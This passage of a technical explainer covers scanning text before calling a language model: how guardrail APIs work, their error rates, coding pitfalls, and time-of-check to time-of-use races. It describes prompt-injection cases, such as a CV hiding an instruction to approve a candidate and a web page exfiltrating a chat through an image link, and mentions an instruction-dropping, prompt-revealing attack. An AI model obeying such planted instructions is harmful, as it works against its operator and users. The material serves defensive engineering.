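# Scanning text before calling a language model, and the risks of a check separate from the call

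## What is in a model call, and why do applications scan it?

Scan-then-call is a pattern for building applications on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents. The application first sends some text to a scanner, which may be a set of rules, a small classifier or another language model (products often call it a guardrail). The scanner returns a verdict, which may be allow, block, a risk score, or a copy of the text with the sensitive parts removed. The application then calls the main model in a separate step. How useful the verdict is depends on what the application sends in that second step, which is usually much more than the user typed.

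### The final request and the model input

Suppose a company runs an assistant for recruiters, and a recruiter types one line: does this candidate meet the requirements for the post? The application does not forward that line alone. It assembles a complete message for the model provider, the final request, which typically contains:

- system instructions, in which the developer sets out what the assistant is for and how it should behave
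- the conversation history, meaning the recruiter's earlier questions and the model's earlier answers
- retrieved documents, here the CV and the job description
- tool results, such as the output of a search or a calendar lookup that the model asked the application to run
- the new user message.

If the model may use tools, the request also includes a definition of each one. All of this has to fit in the context window, the total amount of text a model can draw on while it writes a reply, including the reply itself. Providers measure the window in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. According to *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens and the others 200,000, and one request to a newer model can include up to 600 images or PDF pages. The page also explains that each reply becomes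 part of the input for the next turn, along with everything before it. A document added at the second turn therefore goes to the model again at the third and fourth, and a request with a twenty-token question can also contain hundreds of thousands of tokens that the user never typed.

The model receives this material as one sequence of tokens, which it continues, rather than as a list of separate messages. *Chat templates*, by Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". A chat template is the rule for turning the list into that sequence. It inserts control tokens, which are special markers that show where a message starts or ends and which role (system, user, assistant, tool) it belongs to. Hugging Face gives the example of two models trained from the same base. One template puts a pair of markers around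 each user message, while the other puts a role marker in front of every speaker, so the same conversation produces two different sequences. A model does drastically worse with the wrong markers, and without a marker that opens the assistant's turn, it may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Providers also add and remove text. When a request includes tools, the provider's interface builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own instructions, as Anthropic's *Define tools* explains. On some older Claude models, it also strips the model's earlier reasoning from the history. The application can't be sure of the input's exact length either, since Anthropic's *Token counting* describes its counts as estimates that may include tokens the company added automatically. The model input, which is the token sequence the model processes,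 therefore differs from the final request. An application that calls a hosted model controls the request but usually has no copy of the model input.

### Prompt injection

The main security reason for scanning is prompt injection, in which text written by an outsider makes a model follow instructions its operator did not give. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types this text into the application. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of risks by the software security non-profit OWASP, describes an attacker who tells a customer support chatbot to ignore its guidance, query private data stores and send emails.

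In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the application and plants the text somewhere the application will later read. In OWASP's scenario, a user asks for a summary of a web page containing hidden instructions, which cause the model to include an image whose link sends the private conversation to an outside server. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiting system in which a candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. A scan of the recruiter's question would find nothing wrong, because the instruction is in the CV.

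OWASP published a new edition of its list in August 2026, and practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low, so the ranking reflects practitioners' judgement of the danger more than a count of losses.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because instructions and documents arrive in the same sequence and the model predicts the next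 token from all of it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that they should aim to reduce its likelihood and impact.

The role markers in a chat template do not reliably separate one role's text from another's inside the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by wrapping identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles and training simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When applied to text that was written like a user's message but marked as tool output, they mostly identified it as user text, so the way a passage sounded had more influence than its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak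 data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

In the same experiments, though, most of the models ignored a standard injection on a web page almost every time. Ye and colleagues suspect that such models have learnt to recognise familiar attacks rather than to respect the boundary, and they note that human testers routinely defeat models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, good behaviour on known attacks is weak evidence about new ones, which is a reason to put another check in front of the model.

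### What scanners look for, and the kinds of scanner

Applications also scan for problems that don't involve attackers. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists hate speech, harassment, violence, sexual content and self-harm among the content that filters commonly block. It also covers personal data, confidential business information and other secrets. A customer may innocently paste a card number into a support chat, but the company may not want the number in its logs or in the model's context. Redacting the number is then more useful than refusing the message. Applications can run such checks before the model call, after the reply or around a tool call. Some services, such as the one described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, return only a score from 0 to 1 and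 leave the decision to the application.

The simplest scanners use pattern rules, which search for fixed words, phrases or formats. These rules work well for card numbers but poorly for prompt injection, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in too many ways to list. David C warns against relying on lists of known bad phrases for this reason.

A small classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a score, and the application blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Some classifiers need very little computation, such as the one in Corll's *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), which does little more than add up weights for short runs of characters. Others are compact neural networks, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

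The remaining option is to use a second language model as a judge, giving it the text and an instruction to decide whether the text is an attack. A judge can account for meaning and context, but it is slow, and because it follows instructions, an attacker can try to influence it through the text it is examining. For that reason, Corll argues against using such a model as the first check.

All of these scanners make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless text that the scanner flags, and a false negative is harmful text that it lets through. The table gives results from Corll and from Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), whose paper *From Detection to Decision* compared scanners on 47,611 examples.

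| Scanner | Tested by | Delay per text | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 pattern rules | Corll | under 1 ms | 14% | very few (99% of flags were correct) |
| Character-based classifier | Corll | under 1 ms | 96% | 11% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Corll | 49 ms (median) | 44% | 5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | Lan and colleagues | 46 ms (mean) | 9% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Lan and colleagues | 44 ms (mean) | 7% | 10% |
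| GPT-5.5 as judge | Lan and colleagues | 3.9 s (mean) | 83% | 13% |

The differences in delay are large enough to affect an application's design. Users don't notice 50 milliseconds, but a judge that takes four seconds, and more than six and a half in the slowest 5% of cases, is a long wait before the main model starts. The judge's figures include network time. Cost rises in the same order. Rules and character-based classifiers run inside the application at almost no cost per request, a neural classifier needs a machine to run on, and a judge is a second paid model call whose price increases with the length of the text.

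The detection rates need more careful interpretation. The same 22-million-parameter classifier caught 44% of attacks in one test and 9% in the other. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the attacks tested. About 86% of those in Lan and colleagues' test came from a single benchmark of injections hidden in outside content, whereas Corll's 524 cases covered eight types of attack. Corll was also testing his own tool, on examples similar in make-up to its training data. When he ran it on 2,386 harmless documents about security, many of which quote attacks to discuss them, his tool flagged 52% and Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21%.

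A judge's results also vary with the wording of its instruction, even when the model and the test stay the same. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared four wordings and found that the judge caught from 11% to 93% of indirect injections, while its false positive rate rose from 1.4% to 18.9%. Of two trained classifiers in the same paper, one flagged only 4% of harmless prompts but caught just 8% of indirect injections, while the other caught nearly every attack but flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

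A developer can usually trade false positives for missed attacks, or the reverse, by moving the threshold. But *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that false positives interrupt legitimate work, reduce trust in the safeguard and add running costs, so a scanner with respectable average accuracy may still be unusable. When attacks are rare, false positives can far outnumber the attacks caught. If 100 of 100,000 daily requests were attacks, a judge with the error rates in the table would stop about 83 attacks and about 13,000 harmless requests. Lan and colleagues also calculated that when the threshold allows only 1% of harmless texts to be flagged, none of their scanners catches more than 12.5% of the attacks.

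Unit 42 found the same trade-off in commercial filters when it tested three cloud platforms at their strictest settings. The most permissive platform blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts and 53% of malicious ones, while the strictest blocked 13.1% and 92%. Most of the harmless prompts blocked by the strictest platform were mathematics questions. The middle platform blocked 0.6% and 91%, so it caught nearly as many malicious prompts as the strictest while blocking far fewer harmless ones. But the tests date from before March 2025, and the malicious set had only 123 prompts, mostly requests for prohibited content. Unit 42 is also part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products of its own.

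An obvious way to save computation is to have a lightweight classifier decide the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a judge. Lan and colleagues tried this and found that, to reduce missed attacks to 1%, the system had to send more than 90% of texts to the judge. It still blocked over 40% of the harmless texts, partly because they had set the judge to flag text on very slight suspicion. These proportions would not carry over to a live service, because 88% of the test set was attacks, unlike normal traffic.

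These error rates apply only to the text that the scanner received. The recruiter's application acts on the verdict afterwards, when it combines instructions, history, the CV and tool results into a final request. The provider then converts that request into model input. What can a developer conclude about that call from a verdict on one piece of text?

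## How does scan-then-call work, step by step?

What happens after the scan depends on the code that connects its verdict to the call. Developers usually put this code in a wrapper, a function that the rest of the application uses instead of calling the model directly. The pseudocode below shows a wrapper for an online shop's customer-support assistant, which answers questions about orders and returns.

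```
function answer(customer, message):
    check = scan(message)
    if check.verdict is BLOCK:
        return "Sorry, I can't help with that."
    if check.verdict is REDACTED:
        message = check.text

    history  = load_conversation(customer)
    articles = search_help_centre(message)
    order    = look_up_order(customer)
    request  = assemble(instructions, history, articles, order, message)

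    reply = call_model(request)

    check = scan(reply)
    if check.verdict is BLOCK:
        return "Sorry, I can't help with that."
    if check.verdict is REDACTED:
        reply = check.text

    save_turn(customer, message, reply)
    return reply
```

Suppose a customer writes that the shop charged her twice, and she includes her card number. The scanner returns a copy of her message with a placeholder for the number. The wrapper overwrites `message` with this copy, so the search, the final request and the saved conversation all use the redacted version. If the developer had kept the original in a second variable, any later line could have used it by mistake. Even if only the saving step did so, the card number would reach the model at the next turn as part of the history.

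The wrapper then assembles the final request, which contains the message and other text that the first scan did not check. After the model replies, a second scan checks the reply for problems such as personal data copied from the order record. If this scan blocks the reply, the customer does not see it, but the model has already processed the request and the shop still pays for the call.

The scanner and the model don't exchange any data. The model provider receives the same kind of request whether or not the wrapper scanned the text, so the scanner's verdict affects the call only through the wrapper's `if` statements.

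Some products supply most of this code. *Set up guards*, from the monitoring software company Grafana, describes a library that requests a decision from a scanning service before each model call. The service returns a decision to proceed or abort, and may include a redacted copy of the text, which the library then sends in place of the original. Within a rule, Grafana runs redaction before any other check, so a judge model that runs afterwards examines the same redacted text that the main model will receive.

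### A scan with ApplyGuardrail

Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running models from several companies, and Guardrails is its scanner. The developer first creates a guardrail, which is a stored set of rules covering, for example, topics to refuse, harmful content, forbidden words and personal data. ApplyGuardrail is the interface that runs these rules on a text without calling a model. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), a request contains:

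- `guardrailIdentifier` and `guardrailVersion`, which select the stored rules
- `source`, which is INPUT for text from a user and OUTPUT for text from a model
- `content`, a list of the pieces of text to check
- `outputScope`, an optional setting that makes the response also list most of the checks that found nothing.

The ApplyGuardrail request has no field for the model the application plans to call or for the final request it plans to send, and the response includes no code that the model provider would ask for later. ApplyGuardrail checks what the developer puts in `content` and does nothing further after it returns the response.

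The response has an `action` field with only two possible values, although there are three outcomes that the application has to handle differently.

| Outcome | `action` | `outputs` | What the application should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to act on | NONE | an empty list | send its own copy of the text |
| Text masked | GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED | the text with placeholders | send the returned copy |
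| Text blocked | GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED | one prewritten refusal | show the refusal and not call the model |

AWS illustrates all three cases with a customer called Zaid who asks which car brand is reliable. When the guardrail takes no action, the output list is empty. When it masks names, the list contains the same question with {NAME} in place of Zaid. When it is set to block cars as a topic, the list contains only the refusal the developer wrote in advance.

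In an ordinary support service, the empty list should be by far the most common result. AWS returns no text in this case, so the model receives whatever text the application holds when it makes the call. If other code has shortened, translated or replaced the message since the scan, `outputs` would not show the change. An empty list can also break code that expects an item. The sample code in AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) prints the first item of `outputs` without checking that there is one. This works in the sample because the guardrail blocks the question, but the same line would fail on a harmless message.

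When the guardrail masks text, the application must send the returned copy to the model. If a wrapper stops only when the guardrail blocks text, and otherwise sends the original, the model would receive the card number even though the guardrail had masked it. This mistake is easy to overlook because the guardrail's response correctly shows that it intervened.

Masking and blocking share one `action` value, so the application has to check `assessments`, where each finding has its own action. BLOCKED means that the text must not go to the model, while ANONYMIZED means that the guardrail masked something. Both appear in AWS's blocked example, where the topic of cars is BLOCKED and the name Zaid is ANONYMIZED. A wrapper that checked for ANONYMIZED first would treat the refusal in `outputs` as the customer's masked question and send it to the model. The safe order is to stop if any finding is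 BLOCKED and forward the returned copy only if none is.

The same return values can mean different things in other scanners. In Fiddler's scanner, which works with the LiteLLM gateway (a server that forwards model calls from many applications), NONE lets the request through unchanged, GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED supplies a redacted copy, and BLOCKED returns an error. A developer who moved from Fiddler to AWS and kept the same branching code would treat every AWS block as a redaction.

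Masking is also harder for attached documents than for plain messages. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, which covers using AWS's scanner through the same gateway, explains that the gateway can't rewrite the text of a document, so it blocks the whole request if the rules call for masking something in one. A customer who attaches an invoice with her name on it might therefore get a refusal, while the same name in her message would be replaced with a placeholder.

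The scanner can return the value NONE even when it has found something. Developers can set a guardrail to detect mode, in which it reports findings without acting on them. In an example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter detects violence, but its action is NONE because the developer chose that setting. Detect mode lets developers try out their rules on real traffic and measure false positives before launch. But if someone forgets to switch it off, the wrapper will scan every message and never block one.

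### The coverage field

The response also includes `guardrailCoverage`, which gives the number of text characters the guardrail checked (`guarded`) and the total number. AWS's *apply_guardrail*, the reference for Python developers, lists the same pair for images and defines the total as all the images in the request, checked or not. Here, "request" means the request to the scanner. If the support assistant scans a 150-character message, the field can show 150 guarded characters out of 150. The wrapper may then add the instructions, history, articles and order record, bringing the final request to 30,000 characters, of which the scanner has checked 0.5%.

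The field still helps the developer find text that the application submitted but the guardrail skipped. To learn what share of the final request was scanned, the developer has to divide by its total length, which only the application has.

### InvokeGuardrailChecks returns scores only

In June 2026, AWS added a second interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, which it presents as a tool for agents (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Each request lists the checks to run and the messages to check, so the developer doesn't create a guardrail in advance. The response contains only scores from 0 to 1.

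AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* describes two kinds of score. For harmful content and prompt attacks, the score measures severity, or how strongly the text matches the category. For personal data, it measures how certain the scanner is that a particular item is present. Both move in steps of 0.2. Findings of personal data also include the item's start and end positions, so that the application can remove it. The application also needs to check the field `truncated`, which AWS's *invoke-guardrail-checks* defines as a sign that the number of findings exceeded the limit. If it is set, removing every listed item could still leave others in the text.

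The application then needs its own rules for turning scores into actions. AWS's sample function blocks harmful content that scores 0.8 or above, refers it to a person if it scores at least 0.4 but below 0.8, and only logs it below 0.4. AWS suggests that a financial service might block at 0.4 and a creative writing tool only at 0.8.

The sample code leaves a lot of work to the developer. When the function finds an email address, it records the finding but doesn't remove the address, and it can still return "allow". It doesn't read the scores for prompt attacks, so even a text with the highest possible attack score could come back as "allow". A longer sample, for an agent, checks the user's message for prompt attacks but checks tool output only for violence, hate and personal data, so the scanner wouldn't look for an injection on a web page the agent had opened. That sample also has only a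 comment where the code should respond to the tool-output scores. Sample code in a launch announcement is meant to show how an interface works, and AWS doesn't present it as a finished defence. But an application built by copying it would receive accurate scores and in several cases do nothing with them.

An independent trial shows why the choice of checks and thresholds needs testing. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!* submitted a well-known attack that tells a model to drop its instructions and reveal its system prompt. The scanner gave it 1.0 for jailbreak (an attempt to get round a model's restrictions) and 1.0 for prompt leakage, but 0 for prompt injection. A developer who had requested only the prompt injection category, which sounds like the right one, would have received only the 0. AWS ran the same sentence with a system message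 in front of it and obtained 0.8 for both jailbreak and prompt leakage. The system message may explain the difference, since AWS says the scanner uses message roles as context. If so, the same sentence could score differently in another conversation.

Jinno also compared five pairs of sentences in English and Japanese. In four of them, the Japanese version scored lower for harmful content. One insult scored 0.6 in English and 0.2 in Japanese. With the thresholds from AWS's sample, a person would review the English version, while the application would only log the Japanese one. Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the gap, but the result is a reason to test thresholds separately in each language customers use.

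The new interface is also limited to text, as AWS's *Concepts* explains, whereas ApplyGuardrail can check images too. If the support assistant accepts photographs of damaged goods, the shop needs another scanner for those.

### Why developers separate the check from the call

Developers can choose whether to scan text separately from the model call, at least for models that run on Bedrock. If they name a guardrail in the call itself, Bedrock checks the prompt and the reply as part of that call. This was the main way to use AWS's scanner until AWS introduced ApplyGuardrail in July 2024.

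One reason to separate the check from the call is to use the same rules with models from different providers. ApplyGuardrail works with models that a company runs on its own machines and with models from other suppliers, and AWS names OpenAI and Google Gemini as examples. In *AWS makes guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock*, Vasi Philomin, then AWS's vice president for generative AI, told VentureBeat that the aim was to give customers a wider choice of models. The shop can therefore replace the model behind its support assistant without rewriting its rules on card numbers.

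A separate scan can also run before the application searches for documents to add to the request. If the scan rejects the message, the application avoids both the search and the price of the model call. When the scan is part of the model call, the search has already happened by the time the application gets the verdict. However, a scan that runs before the search can't cover the documents. If outsiders can write or edit any of them, the application needs another scan after the search.

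Agents add another reason. An agent works in a loop: the model requests a tool, the application runs it, and the result goes back to the model. A support agent handling a refund might read the complaint, look up the order, read a note from the courier and then issue the refund through the payment system. AWS points out that one user request can lead to dozens of such steps, each with different risks. It suggests scanning throughout the loop, which lets the developer check the courier's note for injections and the reply for personal data. InvokeGuardrailChecks removes the need, present with ApplyGuardrail, to store a separate guardrail for each combination of rules.

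The scans in a loop also depend on one another. Lakera's *Guard API Endpoint*, the manual for another commercial scanner, explains that each scan checks only the latest exchange or tool call. The scanner uses earlier messages as context but doesn't check them again, on the assumption that they were already checked. An application that skips the scan after one tool call therefore can't rely on the next scan to check what was skipped.

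Scanning before and after every step adds delay. An agent that took ten steps would run 20 scans. If each takes 50 milliseconds, about the speed of the small classifiers in Lan and colleagues' comparison, the scans add one second to the user's wait. If each takes 3.9 seconds, the average for the GPT-5.5 judge in the same comparison, they add 78 seconds. Such delays give developers a reason to scan fewer steps or to start the model before the scan finishes.

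These are good reasons, though most come from companies that sell scanners. In return for the flexibility, the developer has to make sure that the verdict applies to the call, which a built-in scan would largely do for them.

### Five conditions for the verdict to protect the call

The conditions below are about how the scan connects to the call. They don't make the scanner more accurate, so it can still miss an attack even if the application meets all of them.

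1. *The text that the application sends is the text it scanned.* In the support wrapper, this means sending the redacted copy where there is one, and changing nothing in the message after the scan. Some applications can't do this. Grafana gives the example of coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which can't rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model, so they have no use for a redacted copy.

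2. *The application scanned all the untrusted text.* The support wrapper doesn't meet this condition if an outsider can write any part of the order record or the help articles, such as the courier's note. The advice from suppliers varies. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* mentions that an application may need to check only the user's input and leave out search results and conversation history, while Lakera tells developers to include reference documents in the scan. Leaving documents out is reasonable only when the company controls what is in them.

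3. *The scanner and the model read the text alike.* A scanner may cut off a long message that the model reads to the end, or fail to decode characters that the model understands. Its verdict then describes a different text from the one the model works with, even if the application sent both of them exactly the same characters.

4. *The verdict comes before the text has any effect.* The support wrapper meets this condition because it waits for each scan to finish. Some applications run a parallel scan, in which the model starts work while the scanner is still checking. If the model can issue refunds, a block that arrives after the payment has gone out is too late.

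5. *No path reaches the model without a verdict.* The shop may have a nightly job that summarises complaints and calls the model directly, or an older version of the assistant that never used the wrapper. Settings can have the same effect. In Grafana's product, the developer creates the rules in one place and switches on the checks in the application's library in another, where they are off by default. The wrapper also needs a branch for scans that fail, since ApplyGuardrail returns an error in place of a verdict when, for instance, an account exceeds its quota, as AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* notes. To find unprotected calls on Bedrock, Chakraborty, in *Implementing a serverless architecture to detect absence of Guardrails in Amazon Bedrock*, describes a monitoring system that looks for model calls without a guardrail.

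## What is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and when does a scan have one?

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, or TOCTOU, occurs when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then uses it as if the check were still valid. MITRE's widely used catalogue of software weaknesses lists the flaw as *CWE-367*. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 1,408 known cases in July 2026.

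An application that scans text before calling a model has a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw when it scans something that it, or the model provider, will look up again, because the content may change after the scan. Many applications don't have the flaw because they keep the text they scanned and send that same text to the model.

### A file replaced between the check and the use

The standard example, which Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe in detail, comes from the Unix operating system. Some Unix programs run with an administrator's rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file that the user has named. It should do so only if the user could have written to that file without special rights, so it asks the operating system first:

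```
if user_may_write(name):
    file = open(name)
    write(file, data)
```

The operating system looks up the file name separately for each of the first two lines. If the user replaces the file with a link of the same name to the system's password file after the first line runs, the second line opens the password file. The program has an administrator's rights, so the operating system allows this, and the user can now change a file that controls who may log in. The check was correct when it ran, but the program never checked the file it opened. Bishop and Dilger report that several versions of xterm, a common terminal program, had this flaw.

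A program can avoid this flaw by opening the file once and doing all its checking and writing through a file descriptor instead of the file's name. The descriptor is a number that the operating system ties directly to the file when the program opens it. Another program can change which file the name leads to, but not which file the descriptor leads to, so the first program works with the same file throughout.

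GCVE also lists MITRE's most basic advice, which is not to check before use, because the check can create a false sense of security. This can work for files because the program can give up its special rights and let the operating system refuse to open a forbidden file. Unless the provider scans the request itself, a model call has no such built-in refusal, and dropping the application's scan would leave it with no protection.

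In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu (2005) counted 224 pairs of file operations that could form a vulnerable check and use. Their monitoring tools found new flaws in everyday software, including the text editor vi.

### The three conditions

Bishop and Dilger separate the gap in the program from the conditions around it that let an attacker use the gap. For a model application, it helps to divide the second part again, which gives three conditions:

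1. There is a gap between the check and the use.
2. Something the program relies on can change during the gap.
3. Someone who might misuse the program is able to make that change.

An attacker needs all three. The file program is vulnerable when the file is in a shared temporary directory, where any user can replace it. If only the administrator can change the directory, the code has the same gap, but no attacker can exploit it.

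The code alone therefore doesn't show whether an application is safe. Bishop and Dilger designed their analysis tool to report only the gaps, so a person had to check on each computer who could change the files. Similarly, a developer reviewing a scan can find the gap in the source code, but has to check a document's sharing settings or a website's ownership to learn who could exploit it.

They also proved that a file name is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy directory in its path, because replacing any directory can change which file the name refers to. Web addresses have a similar weakness. The content a visitor receives can depend on the domain registration, a redirect, the hosting account and the people who edit the page, and anyone who controls one of these may be able to change the content.

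### Security tools that checked text a program could still change

In the file example, one program makes a mistake. Scan-then-call is more like a family of operating-system security tools in which one component checked a request and another carried it out.

A program opens a file or connects to a network by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Several research systems and commercial virus scanners placed a wrapper around these calls. The wrapper checked the details of each call, known as its arguments, and passed the call on to the kernel if it was allowed. Developers could add such a wrapper without changing the kernel, much as they can add a text scanner without changing the language model.

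Watson found in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) that the safety of a wrapper's check depended on how the program supplied each argument. Some arguments are plain values, such as the number that identifies a running process. The system copies the value once, and the wrapper and the kernel both use that copy, so they can't receive different values. For a file path or a network address, the program supplies only the location in its own memory where the text is stored. The wrapper copies the text from that location to check it, and the kernel later copies it again from the same location to use it. Between the two copies, another part of the program can replace the text.

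Watson tested three wrapper systems and broke the protection in all of them. One was a toolkit that came with 23 Unix wrappers, 16 of which had at least one such vulnerability. The gap between check and use in that toolkit often lasted between 5,000 and 15,000 processor cycles, or about two to five millionths of a second on his machine. In another system it lasted more than 100,000 cycles, or about 30 millionths of a second. The attacks succeeded every time in both systems, and the longer gap made no measurable difference.

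So a developer can't assume that a short gap is safe. Watson's attacking code ran on the same machine and could time its changes precisely, which an outsider attacking a model application can rarely do. But a scan leaves a far longer gap, from tens of milliseconds with a small classifier to several seconds with a judge model.

Watson also described two variants of the flaw that have counterparts in scan-then-call. In the first, the log records one argument and the kernel uses another, so the attacker's activity doesn't appear in the records. A model application would have the same problem if it logged the text it scanned but the model received a later version. In the second, the wrapper replaces an unsafe argument with a safe one, and the attacker changes it back before the kernel reads it. The same could happen to a redacted message if it were saved where another process could overwrite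 it before the call.

In 1976 the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, published a report on operating-system security that used the phrase "time-of-check to time-of-use". In its example, a user asks the operating system to read data into the user's own memory. The system checks the address and queues the request because the device is busy. While the request waits, the user changes the address to one inside the operating system. The system then overwrites part of itself with the user's data.

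Course notes from the University of Washington give a simple remedy for kernels, which is to copy the arguments of a system call before checking them so that the user can no longer change them. System call wrappers couldn't follow this rule on their own, because the kernel would still make a second copy from the original. Watson examined several attempts to protect the arguments in memory and found that they had other flaws or slowed the system down. He preferred designs that either deliver all the arguments to the kernel in one message, so that the wrapper and the kernel read the same values, or put the check inside the kernel, next to the operation it protects. In his 2007 post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, he concluded that the wrappers are a bad idea unless developers are willing to rewrite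 the operating system around message passing.

Delivering the arguments in one message stops an attacker from replacing an argument's text, which Watson calls a syntactic race, but it doesn't prevent a semantic race, in which the text stays the same but comes to mean something else. If the argument is a file path, the wrapper and the kernel can receive the same path and still reach different files. A web address in a model request has the same weakness.

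### What can change between a scan and a model call

When the customer-support wrapper scans a message and finds nothing to redact, it sends the same string to the model. The gap between the scan and the call may last several seconds, but the string is in the application's own memory, where the customer can't reach it, so the second and third conditions are both missing. The customer can send another message, which will get its own scan, but she can't alter the one she has already sent. The string is equivalent to Watson's plain values, so there is no race however slow the scanner is.

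A race becomes possible when the application scans one copy of something and the model later receives another. The table lists common cases.

| What the application uses | What can change after the scan | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed string in memory | nothing | nobody |
| A web address that the provider fetches | the page, image or file at the address | whoever controls the site or can edit the content |
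| A shared document that the application reads again | the text of the document | anyone with permission to edit it |
| A conversation stored on a server | the earlier messages | the user in another window, or another process |
| A prompt template stored by name | the instructions | staff with access to the template |

Web addresses are the clearest case. Some providers accept the address of an image in place of the image. Suppose a customer sends the shop a link to a photograph of a damaged lamp. The shop's scanner downloads the photograph and finds nothing wrong. The application then sends the address to the provider, which downloads the photograph again. If the customer controls the site, she can replace the image between the two downloads. The application's request is identical before and after the scan, so comparing the two versions would not reveal the change. The shop can avoid the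 problem by downloading the image once, scanning that copy and sending it to the provider.

A shared document can leave a much longer gap. Suppose a job candidate gives the recruiters' assistant a link to a CV in an online editor. The application scans the CV when the candidate applies and records that it is safe. A week later, a recruiter asks a question and the application reads the document again to answer it. The candidate has had a week to add an instruction for the model. A faster scanner wouldn't help, because the application is relying on an old verdict for a document that may have changed. It should either keep the version it scanned and use that, or scan the CV again each time it reads it.

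In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) identifies a recurring problem in systems built on agents, which check something once and then trust it indefinitely. Rashidi groups TOCTOU races with permissions that outlast their task and tools whose descriptions change after a user has approved them. Changing tool descriptions directly affect scanning because tool definitions are part of the final request. A developer who scans a supplier's tool description only on the day of installation has not checked the description the supplier provides a month later.

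Conversation history can change between the scan and the call if it is stored outside the request. Some applications send the provider the new message and an identifier for a stored conversation, instead of resending the earlier messages. If the customer has the same chat open on her phone and her laptop, a message from the phone can enter the history while the application is scanning one from the laptop. Even if the application scans both messages, a scanner that uses the history as context will have checked the laptop message against a different history from the one the model receives. The risk is greater if another process can add to the history without a scan. An identifier for a fixed point in the conversation doesn't have this problem.

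Prompt templates usually meet only the first two conditions. A company may store its instructions outside the application's code so that staff can improve them without releasing a new version. If an employee saves a change during a scan, the model receives instructions that the scanner never examined. The employee is usually trustworthy and the change harmless, so this is more likely to be an accident than an attack. An attacker could exploit the gap if they stole the employee's password, or if the company let customers write part of the template.

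Data in the application's memory can also change when different parts of the program share it. A string is safe in most modern languages because the program can't alter it in place, but it can usually alter a list of messages. If two requests from the same customer use the same list, one can add a message while the other is waiting for its scan to finish. The application then sends a longer list than it scanned. To prevent this, the application can make a private copy of the list, then scan and send that copy.

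Bishop and Dilger's distinction between names and descriptors helps in all these cases. A web address, document link, conversation identifier or template name can lead to different content at different times. The text itself doesn't change, and neither does the content behind a reference to a version that nobody can edit.

### Races and mismatches

A scan's verdict can also fail to match the model's input when nothing has changed between the scan and the call. To tell this mismatch from a race, a developer can imagine that the scan takes no time and the call follows instantly. If the problem would disappear, it is a race. Otherwise it is a mismatch, which greater speed won't fix.

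NIST's 1976 report already listed timing flaws and mismatched rules separately. In one example of a mismatch, the routine that granted permission to read a file accepted user names containing a blank, while the routines that changed or removed permissions treated a blank as an error. A user could therefore grant access to a file and be unable to take it back. This flaw didn't depend on timing, because the routines always applied different rules.

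The support wrapper's first scan has a mismatch because it doesn't cover the order record or the help articles. A scanner that cuts off a long message also has one.

A single feature can have both problems. The customer's photograph may change between the scanner's download and the provider's, which is a race. A website can also send different files to different visitors, for instance because it has a separate version for each country, so the scanner and the provider might receive different images even if they request them simultaneously. Shortening the delay between the two downloads would not fix this mismatch. Sending the provider the scanned copy of the image fixes both problems.

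An ordinary test can find a mismatch, because it happens on every run with the same input. A race is harder to find because it may appear once in thousands of runs, when the text changes between the scan and the model call. To test for a race, the developer has to pause the application after the scan, change the document or page, and then check what the model receives.

### How often agents act on something that has changed

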